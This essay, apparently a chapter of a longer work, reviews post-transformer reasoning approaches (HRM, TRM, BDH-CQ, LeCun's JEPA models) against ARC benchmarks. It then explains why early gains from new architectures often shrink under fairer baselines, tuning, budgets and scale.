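Language models that replace attention still reason in the usual way, by writing out their working, called a chain of thought, one token at a time. Two groups of researchers think this is a mistake. One group builds small networks that go over an answer many times internally and output only the result. The other, whose best-known member is Yann LeCun, wants networks that predict events in the world instead of the next word.

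Both groups worry about how mistakes build up. Suppose a model gets each token wrong with probability $e$, and any wrong token ruins the answer. An answer of $n$ tokens is then right with probability $(1-e)^n$, which is 0.7% for 500 tokens and an error rate of 1%. LeCun made this argument in his talks from 2023, and *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives a similar reason for looking beyond language models. But the calculation assumes that a model can't notice and fix its mistakes. Reasoning models do this routinely, as their olympiad proofs showed, so the case for the newer networks depends on their results rather than on this argument.

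### The ARC puzzles

Most of those results come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. In one public task, a grey column separates two panels, and the answer marks the cells that are filled in both. The puzzles need almost no knowledge, and the rule changes from task to task, so memory alone doesn't help much.

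ARC Prize, the foundation that runs a yearly contest on these puzzles, has released three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is the 2019 set. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has harder rules, although people can solve every task without training. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions or stated goal. The first two versions have public evaluation tasks that anyone can download and hidden ones that ARC Prize uses to check claims.

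### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, described a network with 27 million weights, built at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. They called chain of thought "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution" and took their inspiration from the brain, where some regions work slowly and others fast. The model (HRM for short) has a fast module $f_L$ and a slow module $f_H$, and each keeps a list of numbers as its state:

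$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L)$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle. The fast module updates its state twice, then the slow module updates once, and this cycle repeats once, for six passes in total through a four-layer module. The model then reads a draft answer from $z_H$, and a small extra output estimates whether to stop. If the model continues, both states carry over into another round, up to 16 in all. A puzzle can therefore pass through $6 \times 4 \times 16 = 384$ layers of calculation, although the model has only eight layers of weights.

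Backpropagation through all 384 layers would need a lot of memory. HRM's training program traces the error through only the last two passes of each round, corrects the weights, and starts the next round from the current states. Wang and colleagues justified this shortcut with a theorem about networks whose states have settled to fixed values.

Both modules are made of transformer blocks, so HRM is much closer to the mainstream method than its description suggests.

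Wang and colleagues turned each ARC task into about 1,000 variants by rotating, flipping and shifting the grids and swapping colours. If the rule is "fill the closed shape with yellow", one variant might turn the grid on its side and fill the shape with blue. Each variant has its own learned label. HRM receives only the question and this label as input, without the example pairs, so it has to learn during training which rule belongs to which label. Its training data therefore includes the example pairs of the evaluation tasks, but not the answers to their test questions. At test time HRM solves the variants, undoes each change and submits the two most common answers.

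The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from the same year. Wang and colleagues wrote that HRM had potential as a "transformative advancement toward universal computation". They gave no date for that advancement and named no measure of it beyond the puzzles.

### Which parts of HRM did the work

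After the paper went viral, ARC Prize analyzed the model. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 per task, and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 result was real. The drop from the public score was fairly large, but a model that had merely overfitted the public tasks would probably have scored 10% or less.

The team then changed one component at a time and measured the public score again.

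| Component | What ARC Prize changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and slow modules | Replaced them with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Score within about 5 points of HRM's |
| Repeated rounds | Went from one round to two | Score up by 13 points |
| Repeated rounds | Went from one round to eight | Score doubled |
| Learning from other tasks | Trained only on the 400 evaluation tasks, dropping 560 others | 31%, down from 41% |
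| Puzzle variants | Used 30 per task, not 1,000 | Score within 4% of the best |

The brain-inspired part of HRM's design contributed least. Even its five-point lead over a transformer with the same number of weights may be partly due to HRM doing more calculation. The repeated rounds mattered most, mainly during training. A model trained with many rounds but limited to one when answering still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

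*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compares five designs over 16 steps. HRM and two looped transformers kept correcting their answers, while a plain transformer and an older recurrent network stayed at more than 30 wrong cells. So looping helps, and doesn't seem to need two modules running at different speeds.

ARC Prize also concluded that HRM works mostly by training on the test tasks' own examples until its weights encode the rules. This is a legitimate way to solve ARC, but it means HRM can't attempt a new puzzle until somebody trains it on that puzzle, whereas a person or a language model can attempt one just by looking at the examples.

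### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, went further and removed most of HRM's theory. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network with about seven million weights. It keeps two easily interpreted states, the current answer $y$ and the intermediate reasoning $z$. In each pass, TRM updates $z$ six times and then $y$ once, and it makes three such passes per round. Training backpropagates the error through the whole third pass, so TRM doesn't need the theorem HRM relied on.

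Jolicoeur-Martineau doubted that the theorem applied, because HRM's states hadn't settled when the shortcut assumed they had. Her experiments support this doubt. TRM solved 56.5% of a set of very hard Sudokus with HRM's shortcut and 87.4% with the full trace.

| Test | HRM (27 million weights) | TRM (7 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudokus | 55.0% | 74.7% (87.4% without attention) |
| Hard mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |
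| ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public tasks | 5.0% | 7.8% |

ARC Prize gave the TRM paper its first-place paper award for 2025. Two of the paper's results weaken the case that the method could grow into a rival for language models. The version without attention, which was the best at Sudoku, solved no mazes, so the right design depends heavily on the puzzle. Doubling the number of layers lowered TRM's Sudoku accuracy to 79.5%, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributed to overfitting on too little data. To become a rival, TRM would need to keep improving with size on larger data sets, as the transformer did.

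It is also unclear how much of TRM's ARC score comes from recursion. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested the released model and found that the variants and the voting accounted for a substantial share. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small ordinary transformer from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half on one gaming GPU. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM. Like HRM and TRM, it learned a separate label for every puzzle and trained on the evaluation tasks' examples. This shared method probably explains most of all three models' scores.

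### Language models on the same puzzles

TRM's abstract compares it with "most LLMs" (large language models), naming DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison was accurate, but the paper's results also include Grok 4, which scored well above TRM, with 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The gap on ARC-AGI-2 has since become very large.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
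| HRM, 2025 (hidden tasks) | 2% | $1.68 per task |
| TRM, 2025 (public tasks) | 7.8% | Three days of training on four GPUs |
| Best contest entry, 2025 | 24% | $0.20 per task |
| Model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, 2026 | 35.7% | Not given |
| Coding agents on an open-weight language model, 2026 | 87.2% | 12 hours on four small GPUs |
| Best contest entry, 2026 | 91.3% | Not given |

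Four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest, and ARC Prize is now working on a fourth version of the test (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several coding agents independently write programs that might express the rule, run them on the examples and fix them. Another agent checks the results. The system's language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 176 billion weights, which Frieder compressed to fit the contest's hardware.

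A small data-centre GPU rents for well under a dollar an hour, so Frieder's run cost less than $48. HRM's run on ARC-AGI-2 cost $201. The comparison is a little unfair to HRM because the $201 covers all its training, while Frieder started from a model that Alibaba had already trained at great expense. The small networks are still interesting as a test of how much a system can learn from a thousand puzzles and nothing else. This line of work is also improving quickly, as the 76-million-weight model scored more than four times as high as TRM within about a year. But Wang and colleagues promised progress towards general-purpose reasoning, and users who want that care about what the finished system can do.

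Language models went from near-zero to high scores on ARC-AGI-3 within months. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported scores below 1% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model, at a cost of $26,000. Faisal reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% under ARC Prize's standard conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar gain in an earlier model from keeping past reasoning and condensing long histories.

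These scores therefore measure a language model together with its memory software, not the network alone. That doesn't help the case for HRM or TRM, though, because as published, both learn from pairs of questions and answers, and a game with no stated goal doesn't supply any.

HRM's claim to beat leading chain-of-thought models on ARC was true of the models it named, but within months it was no longer true of the leading models. The broader claim has no deadline, so a scorer has to choose one, such as June 2030, five years after the paper. The claim would succeed if, by then, a model that reasons through internal passes, without writing out its reasoning, led a widely used benchmark outside grid puzzles. If no such model exists, the score is "absorbed" if leading language models have adopted the internal passes, and "stalled" otherwise. For now it is "open". A follow-up, HRM-Text, applies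 the design to a language model with a billion weights. This is a sensible next step, but the model is still tiny by current standards.

### Pathway and the "post-transformer" model

Pathway's BDH-CQ tries to fix HRM's worst limitation. Stamirowska, the company's chief executive, told Lorica that developers are essentially gluing chain of thought on top of transformers, which she considers badly suited to dealing with time and learning from experience. BDH-CQ, which has 150 million weights, reads the example pairs one by one and stores what it learns in a running memory $S$. Then it works on the question in a separate internal workspace $H$:

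$$S_t = U(S_{t-1}, D_t), \qquad H_{r+1} = F(H_r, S_K)$$

where $D_t$ is the $t$-th of the $K$ example pairs, and the functions $U$ and $F$ are parts of the trained network. After a fixed number of steps it turns $H$ into a grid. No weights change at test time, so it can attempt a puzzle it has never seen, as a language model can. HRM and TRM can't do that, and ARC Prize puts their costs on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.48 and $1.76 per task.

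*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 29.5% on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, at a cost of $0.0007 per task. Live Science's article *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* says in its headline that the model costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model, and mentions a "post-transformer" era.

The OpenAI model was GPT-5.6 Luna at a low reasoning setting, far from the company's best. It scored 34.2%, nearly five points more than BDH-CQ. ARC Prize listed it at $0.04 per task, which would make BDH-CQ 57 times cheaper. OpenAI then cut the price by 80%, and Engdahl and colleagues lowered the ratio to 11 accordingly.

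Pathway's own cost is less certain. The $0.0007 per task comes from 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia H200 at $3 an hour, but another experiment in the same paper, with the same score of 118 tasks out of 400, gives $0.00265. At that figure, Pathway's model costs about a third as much as Luna. The comparison also sets Pathway's hardware cost against OpenAI's selling price, which has to cover much more than GPU time. Vakde's small transformer scored 44% in a run that cost 67 cents, or about $0.0017 per task if spread over the 400 public tasks.

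The result also calls for caution because Pathway tested the model on public tasks, where HRM had scored about eight points higher than on hidden ones. The paper calls its audit independent, but the auditors, from New York University and the developer Bielik AI, are co-authors. The model also scored about 60% on ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles that was part of its training data.

The most useful part of the paper is a set of new puzzles that Engdahl and colleagues made after training had finished. BDH-CQ learned a new colour code from examples and applied it correctly in all 96 tests. It sorted up to five coloured bars by height almost perfectly, but with eight bars it succeeded only 1 time in 24. Adding an example with eight bars raised that to about half. It could rotate and move a pattern in one step every time, but it never succeeded at swapping two colours and moving the pattern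 together. The model therefore learns rules from examples, but often fails to extend them to larger cases or combine them. More internal computation helps. On the public tasks, reducing it enough to cut the cost by 22% lowered the score to 21%.

Pathway says that early experiments with up to 600 billion weights scale as transformers do, but it doesn't report what those larger models can do. It names ARC-AGI-2 as its next target, which suggests a fair test. By 31 December 2027, a model of this family should score 85% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, as measured by ARC Prize, at a tenth of the cost of the cheapest language-model system with the same score. Passing would confirm the claim about cost, but calling the model "post-transformer" would also require success on language and code. If it fails, it would still be a cheap solver for easy puzzles. Until then, the claim's status is "open".

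### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Beyond his objection to chain of thought, LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the world to learn from. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had been trained on. Critics can fairly answer that most visual data is redundant and that people born blind reason perfectly well. But the estimate explains why he wants machines to learn from video.

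Predicting video is harder than predicting text because a language model can give every possible next token a probability, but nobody can list every possible next video frame. Suppose a car reaches a fork and is equally likely to go left (position −1) or right (position +1). A network that must output a single position, and is trained to minimize squared error, does best by answering 0, where the car never goes. Over a whole picture, this averaging produces a blur. The network also wastes capacity on details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flutter of leaves.

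A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids predicting pixels. One network, the encoder $E$, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, its representation. A second network, the predictor $P$, guesses the representation of the hidden part. Training reduces the distance between the guess and the real thing:

$$L = \big\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \big\rVert$$

where $x$ is the visible part and $y$ the hidden part. The encoder is free to leave out the leaves, because a detail that never appears in the representation costs nothing to miss.

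The system can make perfect predictions without learning anything if the encoder gives the same numbers for every video. The usual way to prevent this is to make $\bar{E}$ a slow copy of $E$ that moves a small step towards it after each update and that gradient descent doesn't adjust directly. This works well in practice, although the theory behind it is still limited. The method also doesn't remove real uncertainty. The encoder can't ignore which way the car went, so LeCun's full design from 2022 adds an input that selects one of the possible futures.

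LeCun told Mitchell that in the 1980s he already thought learning features mattered more than training a system to classify things. That idea succeeded in image recognition, which is the best reason to take his current approach seriously.

### What V-JEPA has achieved

LeCun's group at Meta applied the idea to video in V-JEPA (2024) and V-JEPA 2 (June 2025). They trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a small classifier on top. The classifier identified 77.3% of the actions in a standard test of short clips, such as pushing an object from left to right. The group also set a record for predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next.

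The robot experiment is closer to LeCun's real aim, a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the machine takes a given action. The team added less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, together with the arm's movements, and trained a new predictor that takes an action as input. A person supplies a picture of the goal. The system tries hundreds of possible movements inside the model, makes the one whose predicted representation is nearest to that of the goal picture, and repeats the process. On arms in laboratories it had never seen, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

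That is impressive for so little robot data, and evidence that predicting representations teaches a network something about physical objects. But the tasks were short, and longer ones needed extra pictures of the intermediate steps. Meta also published new tests of physical understanding with the model. People scored between 85% and 95%, and the best systems, including V-JEPA 2, scored well below that.

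V-JEPA 2 also departs less from the mainstream than LeCun's remarks about language models imply. Its encoder is a transformer, trained by gradient descent on GPUs. Of the four layers an alternative can change, it changes only learning, and there only what the network has to predict. To have it answer questions about videos, Meta's researchers connected it to a language model, which wrote the answers.

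LeCun has since left Meta and is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), which works on world models. Any assessment of AMI Labs will have to be based on its own releases rather than Meta's results.

### LeCun's deadline

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that the current kind of language model would last another three to five years. Within five years, he said, "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", at least as the central component of an AI system. The forecast comes due in January 2030, and having a date makes it better than nearly all of Marcus's. The term "central component" is vague, but it can reasonably be read as the part that decides what the system does next.

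On that reading, the forecast succeeds if the most widely used assistants and agents in January 2030 make their decisions with something other than a language model. It fails if they still use language models for this, but it should be scored "absorbed" if those models by then use a world model for physical questions, much as they now use a calculator. The lower end of his range is January 2028, when language models should at least be losing their lead.

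He listed four things that language models lacked: an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. Less than two years later, the results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against his claims about reasoning and planning, because the games reward planning and exploration. The results on memory are mixed, since the best scores needed software that stored the model's reasoning for it. They provide very little evidence about understanding of the physical world, where his case is strongest.

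Yann LeCun's record on narrower forecasts is a reason for caution. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly by 2023.

LeCun could be right about robots even if he is wrong about assistants, so the claim about robots should be tested separately. By the end of 2028, outside testers could give a joint-embedding planner and the best controller built around a language model the same arm, training hours and household tasks. If the planner finishes clearly more of the tasks, including long ones where it isn't shown pictures of the steps, his view of physical learning holds up. A tie or a loss would suggest that video data matters, but that predicting representations is only one of several good ways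 to use it. The Davos forecast is "open", and current evidence suggests it is more likely to end as "absorbed" than as "overtook".

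## Why early results often fail to carry over

Spiking chips, linear attention and small recursive models all showed early gains that later shrank. The same few causes come up each time, and researchers have measured several of them by rerunning other people's comparisons under fairer conditions.

### Weak baselines

The best measurements come from work on solving partial differential equations, where deep learning is the challenger. These equations relate how a quantity changes over time to how it varies in space, and engineers use them to predict how air flows over a wing. A conventional solver divides the space into cells and works forward in short time steps. Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to give approximate answers faster.

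McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper that had compared a network's speed with a conventional solver's on such equations, and found 82. The network was faster in 76, slower in four and had mixed results in two.

They then checked the 76 wins against two rules. The solver must be an efficient one for that equation, and the two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because any solver runs faster at lower accuracy. In a two-dimensional flow, using a quarter as many cells along each side leaves a sixteenth of the cells and usually allows time steps four times as long, which cuts the work by a factor of 64. So a network that gives a rough answer 64 times faster than a very exact solver may be no faster than the same solver on the coarser grid.

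Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 passed. McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten of the results against stronger solvers.

| Reported speed of the network | Speed against a stronger solver |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times faster (the most cited paper) | 7 times faster |
| 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

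In seven of the ten cases, the stronger solver beat the network. The papers that followed both rules tended to report smaller gains, so a very large gain was a warning sign.

Unfavourable comparisons mostly go unpublished. McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than conventional solvers on the problems studied. Only five mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers in which a neural network outperformed a conventional solver. Counting published successes therefore gives almost no idea of how often a method succeeds.

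The two researchers judged the baselines themselves, and they know fluid equations better than most machine learning researchers, so some of their verdicts may be harsh. But they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure, and anyone can repeat the reruns. Supporters of spiking networks also used a weak baseline when they compared energy use with conventional networks running at 32 bits.

### Unequal tuning

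A network's score depends heavily on the many settings its developer chooses, such as the size of each weight update. Suppose a new design and an old one are equally good, and each one's score varies across settings with a standard deviation of half a point. If the inventor tries 25 settings for the new design, reports the best score, and runs the old design once, the new design will lead by about a point on average, because the best of 25 random draws lies about two standard deviations above the average.

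In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues implemented more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase and trained them all with the same data and settings. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. To check their work, they wrote to the inventors of 12 of the techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the code was correct.

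The changes that did help were mostly minor, such as a different activation function, or they made the model larger or slower. Some others had been invented in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the test, which suggests that part of a published gain can come from details of the code that the paper leaves out.

An inventor could fairly object that the common settings suited the plain transformer, which had been around longest. Narang and colleagues answered that a useful improvement shouldn't need special settings. They also tested the objection on one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. The best of 25 configurations lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the plain transformer's 2.182. This answers the objection well for the Universal Transformer but only weakly for the other changes, which they didn't test this way.

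Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes to a model with 1.2 billion weights. They first trained the unchanged model three times from different random starts. The three runs averaged 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53% over 12 tests, so a gap of a few tenths of a point can come from the random start alone. Six changes beat the unchanged model by more than this noise, six did worse and seven were indistinguishable from it.

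Some of the six apparent improvements may have been due to chance. If 19 useless changes each have a 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 62% chance that at least one will. Only two of the six passed a stricter threshold that allows for this, and the larger improvement was 0.9 points.

A failed retest is evidence only against the version that was tested, though. Hyper-connections, which pass information between layers through several channels, scored two points below the baseline when Zhao and colleagues retested them. Their inventors had reported success with a far larger model and a fuller design, which Zhao and colleagues couldn't reproduce in their shared code.

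### Which budget to match: Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

The choice of budget can also decide a comparison. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) appeared in 2024 as a replacement for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plain stack of layers that also makes up a large part of every transformer. An MLP unit and a KAN unit calculate

$$y_j=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}x_i\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad y_j=\sum_i \phi_{ij}(x_i)$$

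The MLP has one weight $w_{ij}$ per connection and applies the same fixed function $\sigma$ everywhere. The KAN learns a curve $\phi_{ij}$ for each connection, usually a spline, which is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces.

Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, worked out what this costs. With $G$ pieces of degree $K$, each connection needs $G+K+3$ adjustable numbers and about

$$9K(G+1.5K)+2G-2.5K+3$$

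operations. For five cubic pieces, that makes 11 numbers and 262 operations, against one number and two operations in an MLP. A KAN can therefore look small if the reader counts weights and expensive if the reader counts operations. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) built one of each with nearly the same number of weights, and the KAN needed 52.9 million operations against the MLP's 1.63 million.

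Yu and colleagues compared KANs and MLPs with the same number of weights, then with the same number of operations. MLPs did better on six of eight general machine learning datasets, all eight image datasets and both audio datasets. KANs were better at fitting mathematical formulas, winning on seven of eight when the weights matched. When the operations matched, KANs won on two, lost on one and roughly tied on the rest. Yu and colleagues then gave the MLP a spline as its activation function, and it equalled or beat the KAN on every formula, so the KAN's advantage there came from the spline.

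The inventors of KANs had also reported that they forget less than MLPs when they learn tasks one after another. Yu and colleagues taught both kinds of network to recognise the digits 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9. After the last group, the largest KAN had 0% accuracy on the first two, while an MLP with as many weights had 74% and 65%.

Later results are mixed. *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) found that KANs did better than MLPs with the same number of weights, but used more operations. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the MLP was slightly but consistently better when both networks used their best settings, though the KAN was preferable among small models. *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports a variant that needs up to six times fewer operations than an MLP of equal accuracy.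 This comparison is more believable than most because the MLPs were trained very thoroughly, but the task was to imitate a randomly generated network. The claim that KANs will replace MLPs has no date and is scored "open".

### Narrow tests

Even in a fair test, a new method can look better than it is if the task suits its design. *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), subtitled "A Paradigm Shift in Neural Modelling", reports its most dramatic result on predicting the cube of a number, with an average squared error of 15 for the KAN and 2,600 for the MLP. A KAN's curves usually consist of cubic pieces, so the shape it had to learn was already built into the network. On the one task with several inputs, classifying wines, the KAN led by 98.4% to 96.3% but used more than five times as many operations.

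**Vicarious** raised much more money on the strength of a narrow test. In 2013 the company announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, 90% of the time. Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* noted that Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had already received as many as 50 such claims. Critics asked for a peer-reviewed paper, according to Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes*, but Vicarious didn't publish one until 2017.

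*A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency* (2017) describes a system inspired by the visual cortex. It represents an object's outline separately from its surface, and an object separately from its background. Because it learns letters one at a time and then explains an image as a combination of them, it can read crowded or overlapping letters without training on crowded examples. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that one model solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs and 57.1% of PayPal's, where 1% is enough to make a CAPTCHA useless. A version tuned to a single style reached 90%. The Vicarious model also performed well when the spacing between letters changed slightly, while ordinary deep networks did badly.

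On a different test, reading words in photographs, a deep learning system needed roughly 300 times as much data as Vicarious's method for about the same accuracy, according to Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do*. But researchers had already trained networks to read such words entirely on computer-generated images, with no human labelling, so the data that Vicarious saved was easy to produce. Data efficiency matters more where examples are hard to get, and the reading test couldn't show whether the method would keep its advantage there.

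Others later attacked the same puzzles with deep learning. *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver*, for example, uses a generative adversarial network (a pair of networks in which one forges examples and the other tries to spot the forgeries). Vicarious moved into industrial robots. According to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*, it had raised $250 million by 2022, when Alphabet's robotics firm Intrinsic bought the business and a smaller research team went to DeepMind. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 293*, described Vicarious as a lab that had spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence. Allowing ten years from 2013, we score the approach as "stalled".

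Dileep George worked at **Numenta** before co-founding Vicarious. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build software based on his theory of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Its model, hierarchical temporal memory, learned sequences through local changes to connections, without backpropagation. Its best-known success was on a benchmark that Numenta itself published in 2015, which tested how well programs flagged unusual readings in streams of data such as server loads. That is useful but far from the general intelligence Hawkins was after, and the model never challenged deep learning on images or language. Numenta later used its ideas about sparse activity to make transformers run faster on ordinary processors. Its original plan also rates as "stalled".

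**Capsule networks** had the strongest backing of the three. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton presented the first working version in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017). A convolutional network can detect a nose and a mouth without keeping good track of how they are arranged. A capsule outputs a list of numbers whose length stands for the probability that something is present, and whose direction describes its properties, such as its tilt. Each capsule $i$ in one layer predicts the output of each capsule $j$ in the next, and the network then repeats

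$$v_j=\mathrm{squash}\Big(\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}\Big),\qquad b_{ij}\leftarrow b_{ij}+\hat u_{j|i}\cdot v_j$$

Here $\hat u_{j|i}$ is the prediction, $v_j$ is the resulting output, "squash" keeps the length of $v_j$ below one, and a softmax turns the scores $b_{ij}$ into the link strengths $c_{ij}$. If the nose and mouth predict a face with the same position and tilt, their links to the face capsule strengthen. A misplaced nose predicts a face with a different position or tilt, so its link weakens.

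The inventors of capsule networks tested them on pairs of handwritten digits that overlapped by 80% on average, which suits a network that assigns parts to wholes. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) reports that they also beat a plain convolutional network on four sets of small images. But on ImageNet they never came close to the best systems, according to *A selective survey connecting ideas in deep learning* (2024). Capsule networks also rate as "stalled", but researchers disagree about why, which matters for the argument between Sutton and Hooker below.

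### Small scale

Most new architectures first appear in small models because large ones are expensive to train. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at several sizes, more than 100 models in all, to test whether a lead at a small size survives. The plain transformer ranged from 16 million to 2.9 billion weights. These are the scores of five designs on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

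| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Transformer with gated linear units | 57.0 | 67.4 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 51.3 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 65.6 | 64.1 |
| Performer (linear attention) | 48.8 | 51.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | Not given |

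The Evolved Transformer beat the plain transformer at the two smallest sizes but did worse at the other three. Performer barely improved after the first increase in size. The plain transformer improved most steadily as the models grew, though it wasn't the best at every size. Some of the differences are probably noise, such as the gated design's odd dip at the large size, so the trend across a row is better evidence than any single score.

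Built-in structure may explain some of these reversals, because it gives a network a head start that matters less as data accumulates. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) measured how closely image networks resemble the visual system of primates. Networks with strong built-in assumptions, such as convolution, were closer when data was limited, and more training data narrowed the gap. The study measured resemblance to the brain rather than accuracy, but error rates could follow a similar pattern. For example, if a structured network starts with a 20% error that falls by a tenth each time the data doubles, and a general one starts at 25% but falls by 15%, both reach about 13% with 16 times as much data. With 256 times as much, the structured network's error is 8.6% and the general one's is 6.8%.

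A larger model can also fail to train. HybridNorm, one of the two changes that passed Zhao and colleagues' strict threshold, collapsed at three billion weights in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500.

In the same study, seven other promising changes completed training at three billion weights, and all seven still beat the baseline. Their order had changed completely, though, and the change that ranked seventh at the smaller size came first. The small experiments weeded out bad ideas fairly well but ranked the good ones poorly. They may also reject designs that only work in large models. Attention Residuals, a technique that Moonshot AI's Kimi team proposed for much larger models, lost about six points in the same test.

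### A moving target

Even an accurate comparison goes out of date. Suppose a GPU does one unit of work per joule and a new kind of chip does 0.25, but the new chip's efficiency doubles every year while GPUs improve by 50% a year.

| Years from now | GPU | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 8.00 |

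The new chip matches today's GPU after two years, which is the date that tends to appear in announcements. It matches the GPU of the day only after

$$t=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(2/1.5)}\approx 4.8 \text{ years}$$

The wait also depends heavily on the two rates. If GPUs improved by 80% a year instead of 50%, it would be about 13 years. The new chip has to keep doubling the whole time, which becomes harder once its developers have used up the easy improvements.

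The mainstream method improves partly by adopting its challengers' best ideas. Two winners in Narang and colleagues' 2021 test were an activation function called SwiGLU and a simpler way of normalising the numbers between layers. By 2026 both were part of the baseline against which Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes. Anyone who had shown a gain over the 2017 transformer would have had to show it again over this improved version.

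A target that stops moving is an opportunity. Progress with support vector machines on ImageNet had slowed by the time AlexNet arrived.

### Chips and software that fit the incumbent

Hooker uses "hardware lottery" to describe cases where the idea best suited to the available hardware wins, even if it isn't the best one. The main example is deep learning, whose main components existed decades before it succeeded. Ordinary processors handle instructions largely one after another and fetch data through a single narrow channel to memory, which makes them slow at multiplying large matrices. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

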